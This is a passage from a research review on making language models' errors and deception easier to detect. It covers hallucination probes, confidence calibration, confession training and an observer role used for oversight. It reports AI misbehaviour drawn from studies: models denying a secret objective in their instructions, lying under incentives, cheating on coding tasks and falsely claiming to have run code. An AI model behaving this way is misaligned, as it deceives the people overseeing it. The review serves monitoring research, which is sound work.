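Training can change the AUROC by changing which errors a model makes, even if the signal gets no clearer. Suppose half of a model's errors are easy to detect, with an AUROC of 0.95, and half are hard to detect, with an AUROC of 0.65. The overall AUROC is 0.80. It rises to 0.95 if training eliminates the hard-to-detect errors and falls to 0.65 if training eliminates the easy ones.

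Researchers can avoid this problem by running the original and the trained model on the same stored text. Ridder and colleagues do not explicitly say that they did this for Llama-2-7B, but the labelled responses in their dataset came from the original models, which suggests that they did. Qwen3-4B, which had written none of those responses, had the highest AUROC in their comparison of models, at 92.69%.

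Because the test uses stored text, changes in the model's answers can't explain the score. But the model is now judging text it didn't write, and it can recognise that the documents don't support a statement, as a separate fact-checking model would. That ability is useful to an overseer, but it isn't evidence that the model registers its own errors as it makes them. Training Qwen3-4B only to detect hallucinations, without the next-token loss, raised the AUROC slightly to 93.11%, and moving the detector to the last layer raised it to 93.68%. The adapted layers therefore detect hallucinations at least as well when the model isn't also trained to generate text.

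RAGognizer's detector performed unevenly on other datasets. For individual tokens, its AUROC was 93.33% on its own dataset, 90.25% on a second set of questions with documents, and 77.03% on a third. LettuceDetect, a detector that reads only the text and was trained on the second dataset, scored 95.60% there. The researchers also tested the detector of Obeso and colleagues, which was trained to check answers against facts about the world. For whole responses, that detector did better than RAGognizer's on two of four datasets. When the prompt contained no documents, it scored 72.29% and RAGognizer's scored 69.26%. Much of what RAGognizer's detector learned therefore seems to concern whether documents support a statement.

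In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much a probe's AUROC can change when fine-tuning includes no loss term for detection. They fine-tuned three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on correct answers to three sets of questions, using LoRA and two variants of it, and fitted new linear probes to each model. On questions from Google searches, the AUROC fell in all nine comparisons, by up to 0.052. On trivia questions, it rose in all nine, by up to 0.056, although the largest rise on Mistral-7B was 0.0011. On questions about a given passage, it rose on two models and fell on the third.

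Each model in that study generated its own answers, so the changes in AUROC reflect both a different mix of errors and different hidden states. Even so, ordinary fine-tuning changed the AUROC by as much as some joint training does. Joint-training experiments therefore need a control model fine-tuned on the same text without the detector.

### Invented details in long answers

Obeso and colleagues placed a linear detector 95% of the way up the model's layers, with adapters in all the layers below. They trained their main detectors on about 25,000 responses from five models.

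Labelling every token in a false detail as false creates a problem. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, but the label covers the whole phrase. The researchers therefore combined a loss on individual tokens with a span-max loss, which considers only the highest score in each labelled phrase:

detection loss = (1 − ω) · Σ wᵢ·BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σ BCE(yₛ, highest p in phrase s)

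BCE is the per-token loss given earlier. The first sum covers all tokens, with a weight wᵢ of 10 for tokens inside a labelled phrase and 1 for the rest. The second sum covers all labelled phrases.

Suppose the detector gives the three tokens of a false phrase scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Before weighting, their individual losses add up to 4.71, mostly from the two harmless tokens that scored 0.1. The span-max loss is only 0.11 because one token scores high. In a correct phrase, the span-max loss is low only if every token scores low. The researchers raised ω from 0 to 1 during training, so the detector first learned from every token and later focused on the most informative one in each phrase.

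Adapters improved the AUROC on every test set:

| Test set | 8B, linear | 8B, adapters | 70B, linear | 70B, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.8535 | 0.8938 | 0.8667 | 0.9048 |
| Medical answers | 0.8560 | 0.8960 | 0.8730 | 0.9057 |
| Trivia | 0.9179 | 0.9651 | 0.9484 | 0.9827 |
| Maths | 0.8450 | 0.8845 | 0.8641 | 0.8750 |

On the 70-billion-parameter model's long factual answers, the share of errors caught at a 10% false-alarm rate rose from 64.5% to 72.3%. The training data included no medical or maths questions, so the improvement on them did not depend on having seen that kind of question. But on maths, the adapters lowered the share of the larger model's errors caught at the same false-alarm rate from 68.8% to 64.8%, even though the AUROC rose.

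The trivia scores are less informative than they look. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five, which removes borderline questions and leaves easy ones to be compared with hard ones. On the smaller model, the uncertainty of the next-token probabilities alone scored 0.9382, higher than the linear probe.

The detectors' AUROC on answers written by other models was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUROC on the original model's answers. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the detectors mostly rely on features of factual accuracy that models share. An overseer could therefore run an adapted copy of the model as a separate monitor and leave the model that writes the answers unchanged, although each answer would then be processed twice.

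The adapters might also help only because they make the detector bigger. In that case, a larger detector on an unmodified model should do as well. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report that replacing a linear probe with a small neural network on an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B raised the AUROC from 0.9022 to 0.9528. But they give identical figures for accuracy and AUROC, which are different measures and would rarely match exactly. The share of errors caught at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 68.9% to 70.2%. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* found almost no benefit from neural networks over linear probes.

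A detector that reads one token's hidden state at a time can use only what the model has already stored there. Adapters in the lower layers can change what the model collects from earlier tokens, so they may bring together information that the original hidden state didn't contain. The gain could then come from the adapted layers helping to detect the error, rather than from the model's own mistake leaving a clearer trace.

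The researchers also used the adapted detectors to stop the 70-billion-parameter model from answering when the detector's score crossed a threshold of 0.5. Their figures imply that out of 1,000 short factual questions, the model gave about 212 right and 549 wrong answers without the detector, and 96 right and 95 wrong answers with it. They did not test the same system with a plain linear probe, so the experiment doesn't show how much the adapters contributed.

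Neither RAGognizer nor this study tested whether the trained signal improves a detector that already combines the text, the output probabilities and repeated answers. On unmodified models, hidden states appeared much less useful when tested this way.

### The cost to general ability

Adapters trained only for detection make the model worse at other things. Obeso and colleagues measured this on Llama-3.1-8B by having GPT-4.1 compare the adapted model's answers with the original's. A win rate of 50% means the two are equally good. They also tested both models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

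| Configuration | Divergence from original | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.8535 |
| Adapters, no constraint | 0.1048 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.8938 |
| Next-token loss, weight 0.01 | 0.0502 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.8938 |
| Next-token loss, weight 0.5 | 0.0610 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.8880 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.01 | 0.0506 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.8939 |
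| KL penalty, weight 0.5 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.8898 |

Without a constraint, the adapted model lost 7.5 points on MMLU, and the judge preferred its answers only about a third of the time. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.5 removed both losses and kept 90% of the gain in AUROC. The model's next-token probabilities hardly changed, so learning new text is unlikely to explain the gain.

These weights are on a different scale from RAGognizer's λ. Obeso and colleagues multiply the detection loss by one minus the weight, so a weight of 0.01 makes the detection loss count 99 times as much as the constraint, and a weight of 0.5 makes them count equally, which corresponds to a λ of 1. At a weight of 0.01, the constraint was too weak to preserve the quality of the model's answers.

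The type of constraint also matters. The next-token loss trains the model to predict the training text, which may differ from what the original model would have written. With a weight of 0.5, it preserved the MMLU score but left a divergence from the original model of 0.0610, 13 times as large as with the KL penalty. The researchers found that a stronger next-token loss didn't consistently bring the model closer to the original, and could move it further away through overfitting. RAGognizer relied on the next-token loss. Ridder and colleagues checked that the model's responses remained well formed and relevant, but they didn't test it on benchmarks unrelated to hallucination, so how much general ability it lost is unknown.

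Whether the training changes what the model says may depend on which layer the detector is attached to. Obeso and colleagues saw the more cautious answers only when the detector was at the last layer and the constraint was weak. In one example, the adapted 70-billion-parameter model named the wrong referee and immediately added that it could not confirm the name. The model computes its next-token probabilities directly from the last hidden state, so a detection loss applied there affects its choice of words more directly than one applied at an earlier layer.

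### How label errors limit the scores

Errors in the labels limit how well a detector can score. In the audit by Obeso and colleagues, the labelling procedure found 80.6% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered details. The researchers warn that real answers may be harder to check than the audit's Wikipedia-based text.

Missed errors and false flags have different effects. When the procedure labelled a phrase containing a planted error, it always marked the phrase as false, so the missed 19.4% had no label. In training, the tokens of a missed error count as ordinary background, so the detector learns to give them low scores. Giving labelled phrases ten times the weight of background text limits the damage. In testing, missed errors are not counted, because the researchers score only labelled phrases.

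The false flags put true details among the supposed errors and lower the highest score that an accurate detector can reach. Suppose a perfect detector gives every false detail a score of 1 and every true detail a score of 0. If π is the share of labelled details that are really false, the share of flagged details that are really false is

a = π / (π + 0.158·(1 − π))

The detector ranks those above every detail labelled as correct and ties on the rest, so its measured AUROC is a + (1 − a)/2. The maximum is 0.81 with 20% false details and 0.93 with 50%.

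The adapted detectors scored about 0.90 on long answers. If the audit's false-flag rate holds for real answers and about a fifth of the details are false, that is higher than a perfect detector would score against these labels. A detector could exceed that score by learning the labeller's mistakes as well as the model's. The labelling procedure counted a detail as hallucinated when the search found too little information, so a detector could raise its score by flagging obscure details that are true but hard to verify. This could also explain part of the gain from adapters.

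The researchers also relabelled 224 answers with Claude Opus 4, a stronger model than the Claude 4 Sonnet that had made the original labels. The AUROC rose from 0.9100 to 0.9233 on the smaller model and from 0.9330 to 0.9406 on the larger one. The scores therefore don't depend on one labeller, but two models from the same company with the same search tool may make similar mistakes. A test set labelled by people would show how much of the gain is real, but the human check covered only 50 details, too few to measure a difference of 0.04.

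### Training the model against a fixed probe

In the experiments described so far, the detector and the model trained together. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment in which the probe stayed fixed and only the model changed. The training rewarded the model for making its lies easier to detect, which is the reverse of a probe penalty. The experiment concerned deliberate deception rather than factual error, but it shows what can happen when a model trains to fit an existing probe.

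The author fitted a linear probe to Llama 3.1 8B using role-playing scenarios in which the model had an incentive to lie, following a method from the safety organisation Apollo Research. The probe worked well on new role-playing examples and on simple facts the model had to state truthfully or falsely. It did reasonably well on another set of incentives to lie, but failed on scenarios about insider trading. The author then fine-tuned the model on the role-playing examples with LoRA, using the probe's loss and a KL penalty. In earlier runs without the penalty, the model soon stopped producing coherent text.

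After fine-tuning, the probe did better on role-playing examples not used in training, but worse on the other kinds of deception. The model had therefore learned something that predicts lying throughout the role-playing set but not elsewhere, rather than only memorising individual examples.

The author considers two explanations. The training may have strengthened an accidental feature of the role-playing data that is unrelated to deception, or a real feature of one kind of deception that is rare in the other datasets. The author thinks the accidental feature is five times as likely.

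Later work on deception probes is compatible with both. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied the same 8-billion-parameter model. The directions their probes weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of the training data, while other directions represented honesty versus deception more abstractly and generalized to new datasets. When they limited a probe to directions that a language model judged likely to transfer, it closed 78% of the performance gap with a probe trained on the test distribution for one insider-trading dataset, but only 25% for a dataset about deliberate underperformance. If a fixed probe already relies on surface features, training the model to raise the probe's scores would probably amplify those features. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), on the other hand, argues that deception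 takes such different forms that a single universal probe may not be realistic.

Overfitting seems to be at least part of the problem. When the author halved the adapters' rank from 64 to 32, which also halved the number of trainable weights, the improvement on role-playing remained and performance on other datasets recovered, but only partly. The breadth of the training data may matter more. Obeso and colleagues trained their adapters on thousands of prompts covering many subjects, and those adapters improved detection on medical and maths questions absent from the training data.

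Readers of the post suggested controls the author had not tried. One was to fix the probe to a random direction. If the model learned to mark its lies along that direction just as well, fine-tuning would be creating a new marker, and the trace the original probe had found would not matter. Another was to train the probe and the model together. RAGognizer does this for hallucinations, and its uneven results on other datasets suggest that joint training does not solve the transfer problem. Readers also suggested testing more combinations of training and test data. The author had tried one, fitting the probe to simple facts and fine-tuning the model on role-playing, with similar or slightly worse results.

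### Smaller changes to the model

Some methods reshape hidden states without fine-tuning the model's weights, which avoids most of the harm to general ability. Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, train a single vector and add it to the hidden states at one layer while the model runs. This shifts all the hidden states equally, so it doesn't separate them at that layer, but later layers can respond differently to true and hallucinated content. The researchers train the vector on a few labelled examples, then use it to label more of the model's answers and continue training on the most confident cases. They report strong results across datasets.

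*Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) keeps the model frozen. The method slightly alters the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning, lets the model finish its answer, and records whether the answer changes. It then trains a separate transformation that groups hidden states by how stable their answers are, and a probe uses the transformed states to detect hallucinations. According to the paper's theory, the probe's error rate can approach the rate at which stability fails to match correctness. The method should therefore have difficulty detecting errors that the model repeats consistently, which are also the hardest for other detectors.

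*Right Makes Might* (2026) uses a loss on hidden states to improve accuracy rather than to make errors easier to detect. During reinforcement learning on maths problems, the loss trains the model to produce similar final-layer hidden states whenever it answers the same problem correctly. Making these states more similar might also make wrong answers easier to detect, but that would have to be tested.

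### Making errors visible in the output

Fine-tuning can also make a model's errors easier to detect from its answers alone. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers had mixed effects on probes but consistently improved detectors that compare repeated answers. For Mistral-7B on trivia questions, fine-tuning raised the AUROC of one such detector, which counts how many repeated answers support the original one, from about 0.80 to 0.90.

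The researchers link this to more uniform answers. If a model sometimes answers in one word and sometimes in a paragraph, a detector may count differences in style as disagreement. Prompting Llama-3.2-3B for short answers reproduced the improvement on questions about a given passage, but not on trivia or search questions. Whatever the cause, fine-tuning raises the baseline that a trained internal signal has to beat.

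Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, target errors that a model repeats. Their detector uses semantic entropy, which groups a model's repeated answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(C)·log₂ p(C)

Here p(C) is the share of answers in group C. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 1. In a pilot test, Llama-3-8B gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations, so the detector could not catch them.

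The researchers fine-tuned the model on several differently worded versions of each correct answer, then on examples that rewarded varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. Afterwards, the model varied its wording on all questions, but the meaning of its answers varied mainly when it was wrong. Averaged over three models and three datasets, the AUROC was 0.71 before fine-tuning, 0.74 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.76 after both stages of the new method. About half of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning.

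## Experiments that train a model to report on itself

Developers can train a model to report whether its own answer is wrong, either in words or as a probability, instead of fitting a detector to its hidden states. An overseer then needs no access to the hidden states and can ask about problems that no probe covers. But the model may base its report on clues that any reader could find in the text, or the report may only sound plausible.

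### Stated confidence

The simplest self-report is a number for the model's confidence in its answer, and without training to report it, models usually give a high one. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) studied eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, whose stated confidence averaged about 95% to 99%. In seven of them, a linear probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88. Cacioli then used LoRA to fine-tune the models to state the probe's score for each answer as their confidence. In models with up to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence then recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

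Cacioli also swapped hidden states between runs at the token where the model gives its confidence. This changed the confidence in both directions and left 83% of the answers unchanged, while the same swap in the middle of the question had no effect beyond chance. The model apparently already had the information, but that information did not reach the point where the model writes the number.

A report can rank answers well and still give misleading numbers. In a well-calibrated model, answers with a stated confidence of 70% are right about 70% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

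ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for half its answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% confidence for the other half, of which 40% are right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the reasoning model Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions and scored each attempt with a probe at the last token before the answer. They then replaced the confidence stated in the model's text with the probe's score. In one example, the model had wrongly named York as the first British European City of Culture with 85% confidence, and the edit lowered this to 66%. They fine-tuned the base version of the model, which had not yet had chat or reasoning training, on 10,000 edited texts.

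On trivia, the ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.024 and the AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.928. On three other sets of factual questions, the average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113 and the AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. The same fine-tuning without the probe's scores left the ECE on those sets at 0.522, so the improvement came from the scores.

The researchers also tried labelling each answer with the share of the model's repeated answers that were correct. This share estimated the model's accuracy more closely than the probe did, but training on it produced a worse-calibrated model, with an ECE of 0.227 on the other question sets. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn the probe's ranking because that ranking comes from the model's own hidden states. They suggest that some of the variation in accuracy isn't reflected in those states, so the model can only memorise it.

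The trained confidence also inherits the probe's weaknesses. The probe's AUROC was only 0.65 among answers to the same trivia question, so its scores mainly showed which questions the model could answer. On multiple-choice questions where the model picked the same wrong answer in every order of the options, the probe's average score was still 0.67, and the trained model's confidence stayed high.

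Training on actual accuracy does not reliably solve this problem. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, fine-tuned ten models, each with a linear probe, to predict the probability they would give to the correct option before they answered. The researchers compared these predictions with accuracy and with consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. If a model puts all its probability on one wrong option, its consistency is 1 and its accuracy is 0, so a report that tracks consistency would indicate full confidence in that option.

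On arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. On medical topics absent from its training data, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.94. The model never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, although it reliably chose the wrong option on many questions. Across the ten models, the predictions began to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to new subjects. They tracked accuracy only later, and only on questions similar to the training data. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports a related gain in Llama-3.1-8B, but it compares the model's stated confidence with its uncertainty over the options, and this comparison would not reveal confident errors.

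The choice of training examples matters too. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained a small model to state how often its repeated answers to a question agreed. The preregistered version used only questions whose most common answer was right, and it failed because the target values varied too little. The researchers obtained a positive result after adding 893 questions whose most common answer was wrong, a change they had not preregistered.

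### Admitting mistakes and lies

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained the assistant to confess to misbehaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) groups their work with methods that train a model to give a narrow kind of report, such as an admission of error, rather than to answer any question about itself accurately.

Training a model to admit factual errors can also lead it to admit hidden objectives. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Both times, a follow-up asked whether the answer was true, and the training example gave an honest reply. The researchers then gave the model tasks with a secret objective in its instructions, such as booking flights on only one airline despite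 much higher prices, and told it not to reveal the objective. When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret objective, for an F1 score of 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 and admitted to a nonexistent objective at most 1% of the time.

However, the secret objective was in the model's prompt, so the model could confess by repeating that text. It also confessed whether or not it had carried out the objective. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a model more likely to disclose information it has been given, but such disclosure cannot reveal errors the model has not registered.

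Training a model to report one kind of lie may not help it report another. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, the AI company Anthropic says it got open models to lie in 12 settings and fine-tuned them to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC of their answers rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Larger models without this training often did better.

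### A separate observer role

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tests a more general reporter. Chat models use markers in the text to show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. The researchers added two more roles to Qwen3.6-27B, one for questions about the assistant and one for an observer that answers them. The observer can predict what the assistant will do or describe what it has done. The assistant and observer share weights, but the observer's answers stay out of the assistant's context. The separate role let the researchers train the observer only for accuracy.

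The first training stage used 49,900 examples of questions with model-written answers, in two equal parts:

- For predictions, the researchers sampled five responses from the assistant to each prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote questions about them, with answers that had to fit at least four of the five. The observer saw only the prompt.
- For descriptions, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to speak with Victorian formality, and Claude wrote a question and answer about the response. The observer saw the response but not the instruction.

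These labels contain mistakes. In 15.2% of the descriptions, the answer quoted a passage that appeared in a different response to the same prompt.

The second stage used reinforcement learning to teach the observer to reason before answering. In one task, it had to pick out how the assistant would respond from options based on several models' responses. In the other, it estimated how often the assistant would show some behaviour after a change to the prompt. To check the estimate, the researchers sampled ten responses to the changed prompt and counted how many showed the behaviour. The reward was

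reward = 1 − (p − y)², where y = (k + ½)/11

Here p is the observer's estimate and k is the count. If two of the ten responses show the behaviour, y is 0.23. An estimate of 0.30 then scores 0.995, and an estimate of 0.90 scores 0.55.

In both stages, the researchers also trained the assistant to keep its output probabilities close to the original model's on text it generated itself. Its benchmark scores mostly stayed within a few points of the original's.

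The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour that were not in its training data:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same type of training in the assistant role | 0.877 |
| Assistant fine-tuned on examples of honesty | 0.864 |
| Outside model (GLM-5.3) reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about hidden states | 0.796 |
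| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |

These figures use the probabilities the observer assigns to each possible answer when it responds immediately. When it reasoned before stating a probability, its AUROC was 0.719 before reinforcement learning and 0.823 after, about the same as GLM-5.3's 0.822. The researchers think the lower scores come mainly from the format, because a stated percentage is coarser than the underlying probabilities.

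The observer's lead over honesty training is less general than the averages suggest. With a special prompt that asked for honest answers, the honesty-trained assistant reached 0.884:

| Test | Items | Observer | Honesty training with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an ethical judgement to match the user's | 1,500 | 0.863 | 0.868 |
| Changing an answer when the user states a harmful purpose | 146 | 0.814 | 0.835 |
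| Cheating on coding tasks | 40 | 0.985 | 0.965 |
| Claiming to have run code or to be human | 400 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Shifting an estimate because of irrelevant stakes | 262 | 0.890 | 0.767 |

Without the last test, the two averages would be almost identical. The coding test has 20 cases of cheating and 20 of acceptable behaviour, which can be paired in 400 ways, so the difference of 0.020 comes from only eight pairs.

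None of the tests measures ordinary factual errors. In the test with a harmful purpose, the researchers asked each question 15 times in a neutral way and counted an answer as a lie if it differed from the model's usual one. A false answer that the model always gives therefore counts as honest. Lies made up 73 of the 4,056 clear cases, or under 2%, but the test used equal numbers of lies and honest answers. At the original rate, most of the observer's alarms would probably be mistaken.

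The study covers one model, and the assistant wrote the test transcripts without reasoning first. The researchers did not test models with planted hidden goals, and they scored only the observer's choice between fixed answers, not its explanations.

### What access to the model's internals contributes

The researchers trained two larger models on the same descriptions of Qwen3.6-27B to test whether the training data alone could explain the result. Inkling-Small reached 0.684 and Nemotron 3 Super reached 0.647, although the appendix gives no figure above 0.663 for Inkling-Small. These models could learn how Qwen tends to behave, but they had no access to its weights or hidden states. The researchers conclude that such access improves oversight.

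The gap probably overstates the benefit. GLM-5.3 also read only the transcript and had none of this training, yet it scored 0.828, so lack of access cannot be the only reason the two trained outsiders were poor monitors. Training GLM-5.3 on the observer's data would give a fairer comparison. The researchers could also train Inkling-Small to observe itself. If it still did badly, the cause would be the model or the training method rather than a lack of access.

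Sharing weights also gave the observer most of the assistant's knowledge and habits, which could help it work out what the assistant would do in another situation. The main tests used transcripts written before observer training, and the adapter had since changed the weights, so the observer worked from hidden states it had recomputed from the text, not the exact ones that had produced the answer.

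The observer also did not report everything that the hidden states contained. In a separate multiple-choice test, each method predicted features of a response from the prompt alone. The activation oracle was right 71% of the time, the observer 63% and the assistant itself 58%.

### Why the assistant became easier to monitor

Observer training unexpectedly raised the average AUROC of every other monitoring method when the researchers collected new transcripts from the trained assistant. The score for asking the assistant directly rose most, from 0.776 to 0.892. The activation oracle rose from 0.796 to 0.849 and GLM-5.3 from 0.828 to 0.848, while the observer fell slightly to 0.899. Most methods improved on ethical judgements, harmful purposes and estimates, but got worse at detecting cheating and false claims.

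One explanation is that the assistant now behaves in ways that are easier to detect. Its median response to a sample of the description prompts did fall from 462 to 314 words, and of the 29 questions on which it lied under a harmful purpose, there were 14 on which it had not lied before. The researchers consider this unlikely to be the main factor because GLM-5.3, which training did not alter, gained the least on average. But on ethical judgements, GLM-5.3's AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.799. An unchanged monitor can improve that much only if the transcripts are easier to judge, so changed behaviour or a different mix of cases must explain part of the gain there.

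The observer's skill at reporting may also have transferred to the assistant. This fits the large improvement from asking the assistant directly, and it could happen without changing how the assistant behaves.

The third possibility, that training may have made the assistant's hidden states easier to read, is the most relevant to a deliberate error signal. On ethical judgements, the activation oracle's AUROC rose from 0.638 to 0.829 after observer training. Honesty training left the AUROC at 0.639, even though it improved every method that used the transcript. Observer training therefore seems to have changed the hidden states in a way that honesty training did not. However, each assistant produced its own test cases, so differences between the cases could explain some of the contrast.

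As with joint detection training, the researchers could run both the original and the trained model on both sets of transcripts to distinguish a change in the hidden states from a change in behaviour.

Training the assistant role directly produced similar gains. The one clear loss was in detecting invented code runs, where the activation oracle's AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.684, whereas it was still 0.854 after observer training. This difference favours training a separate observer role. The two roles still influence each other through their shared weights, which is one reason the researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant.

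### Reading an internal state or predicting behaviour

An observer could be accurate because it reads the assistant's internal state, or because it has learned to predict the assistant's behaviour as an outsider would. The difference matters most when the assistant behaves unusually, because a prediction based on its normal behaviour would then be wrong.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model can explain or predict its own behaviour better than other models can. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than other models' explanations, in all five model families tested. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to answer questions such as whether a change to the prompt would change their answer. Training improved three models' predictions but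 did not consistently make a model better than other models at predicting its own behaviour. For example, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model did.

Even an advantage in predicting itself would not show that a model introspects, because the model could achieve it by simulating its own response. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states beyond what the input reveals, and the model must represent something about its own processing, such as that it was guessing. The first condition could be enough for an overseer, because an alarm that responds to an internal state is useful even if the model doesn't represent that state as its own.

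Earlier experiments often fail to establish even this much. In one design, models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' hidden states. Singh and colleagues found that classifiers given only the input predicted the labels as well. In another design, researchers inject a concept into a model's hidden states and ask whether anyone has tampered with them, so the report does depend on internal states. But four open models also often reported tampering when only the wording of the prompt had pushed them towards the concept. They seemed to detect something unusual rather than a change to their hidden states, so their reports don't show that they represent their own processing.

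A stronger test is whether a report and the behaviour it describes have the same internal cause. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character gave random weights to five features, such as a washing machine's price and noise, so the model could not guess the weights from common sense. The researchers trained the model only on the choices, never on reporting the weights, and later asked it to state them. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

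The researchers then trained 32 pairs of small adapters on new characters. In each pair, both models chose well but only one reported its preference weights accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, then compared the two patterns. Their similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, so accurate reports relied more than inaccurate ones on the parts of the model used for the choices. In a smaller model that had failed to report its weights accurately, training only the early layers made its reports much better. A trained error signal might likewise need to arise early enough for later layers to report it, but these experiments concerned preferences rather than errors.

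To test reports of errors, researchers could change the internal signal while keeping the visible text fixed, so that clues in the text could not explain a change in the report. They could take the direction that a probe uses to separate wrong answers from right ones, add it to the hidden states or remove it, and see whether the observer's report changes. As controls, they would need random directions of the same size and prompts that merely make the model doubt itself. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses the same basic approach for other internal states.

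A model may also be able to name an internal state without reporting it when asked. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gave models an artificial "pain" state that changed their behaviour and could still be read at the point where they form their answers. A model could learn to name the state without error. But no method of asking produced more reports of the state than matched controls did, except in one case, where the difference was 2.2 percentage points. Teaching a model to name an error signal may not be enough to make it report its errors.

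## Whether the error signal affects the answer

A probe can predict a model's mistakes from its hidden states even if the model doesn't use the information that the probe detects. In that case, changing the signal wouldn't change the output. It should change the output if the signal makes the model, for example, decline a question or check a calculation. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states or removing it while the model runs, and by patching, which means replacing hidden states with ones from another run.

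### A strong signal in wrong solutions

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on maths problems, which they solved step by step. The researchers trained linear probes on 100 problems to detect wrong solutions from the hidden state at the last token of each solution. On 200 other problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUROC of 0.95. When the researchers asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5, wrong solutions averaged 4.55 and right ones 4.87. In one example, the model multiplied a farm's daily milk by 30 instead of 7 to get a weekly total. It rated its confidence 5, while the probe put the chance of an error at 0.93.

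The signal also appeared early. A probe at the end of the first step had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the words of that step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors internally but express confidence in them.

The study's tables give different AUROCs for complete solutions by Qwen2.5-3B: 0.95 in one and 0.80 in another, which covers 89 solutions. The first-step result appears once with 89 solutions and once with 200. The researchers say the first step captures 98% of the full signal, but they compare it with the lower figure, 0.80. Measured from chance level, the first step's AUROC of 0.79 is only about 63% of the way to 0.95. The word classifier is also a weak baseline. With better text features, Subhnil and colleagues nearly matched their probe on complete solutions.

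Problem difficulty could explain much of the high score. To control for it, the researchers generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average error scores of the two groups differed by 0.55 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed. For Qwen2.5-14B, the difference was 0.13, which is outside the range of 0.55 to 0.83 that the paper's text gives across models. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, right solutions had higher error scores than wrong ones across the 14 problems compared.

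Some of the failures may have been unfinished solutions rather than reasoning errors. Unexpectedly, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 33% of the problems, while the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 62%. The researchers limited solutions to 512 tokens, so the larger model may have run out of tokens. A probe at the last token could easily detect an unfinished solution.

### Four attempts to correct the errors

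Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the answers. For steering, they subtracted the probe's direction ŵ, scaled to length 1, from each hidden state h:

new h = h − α·(h·ŵ)·ŵ

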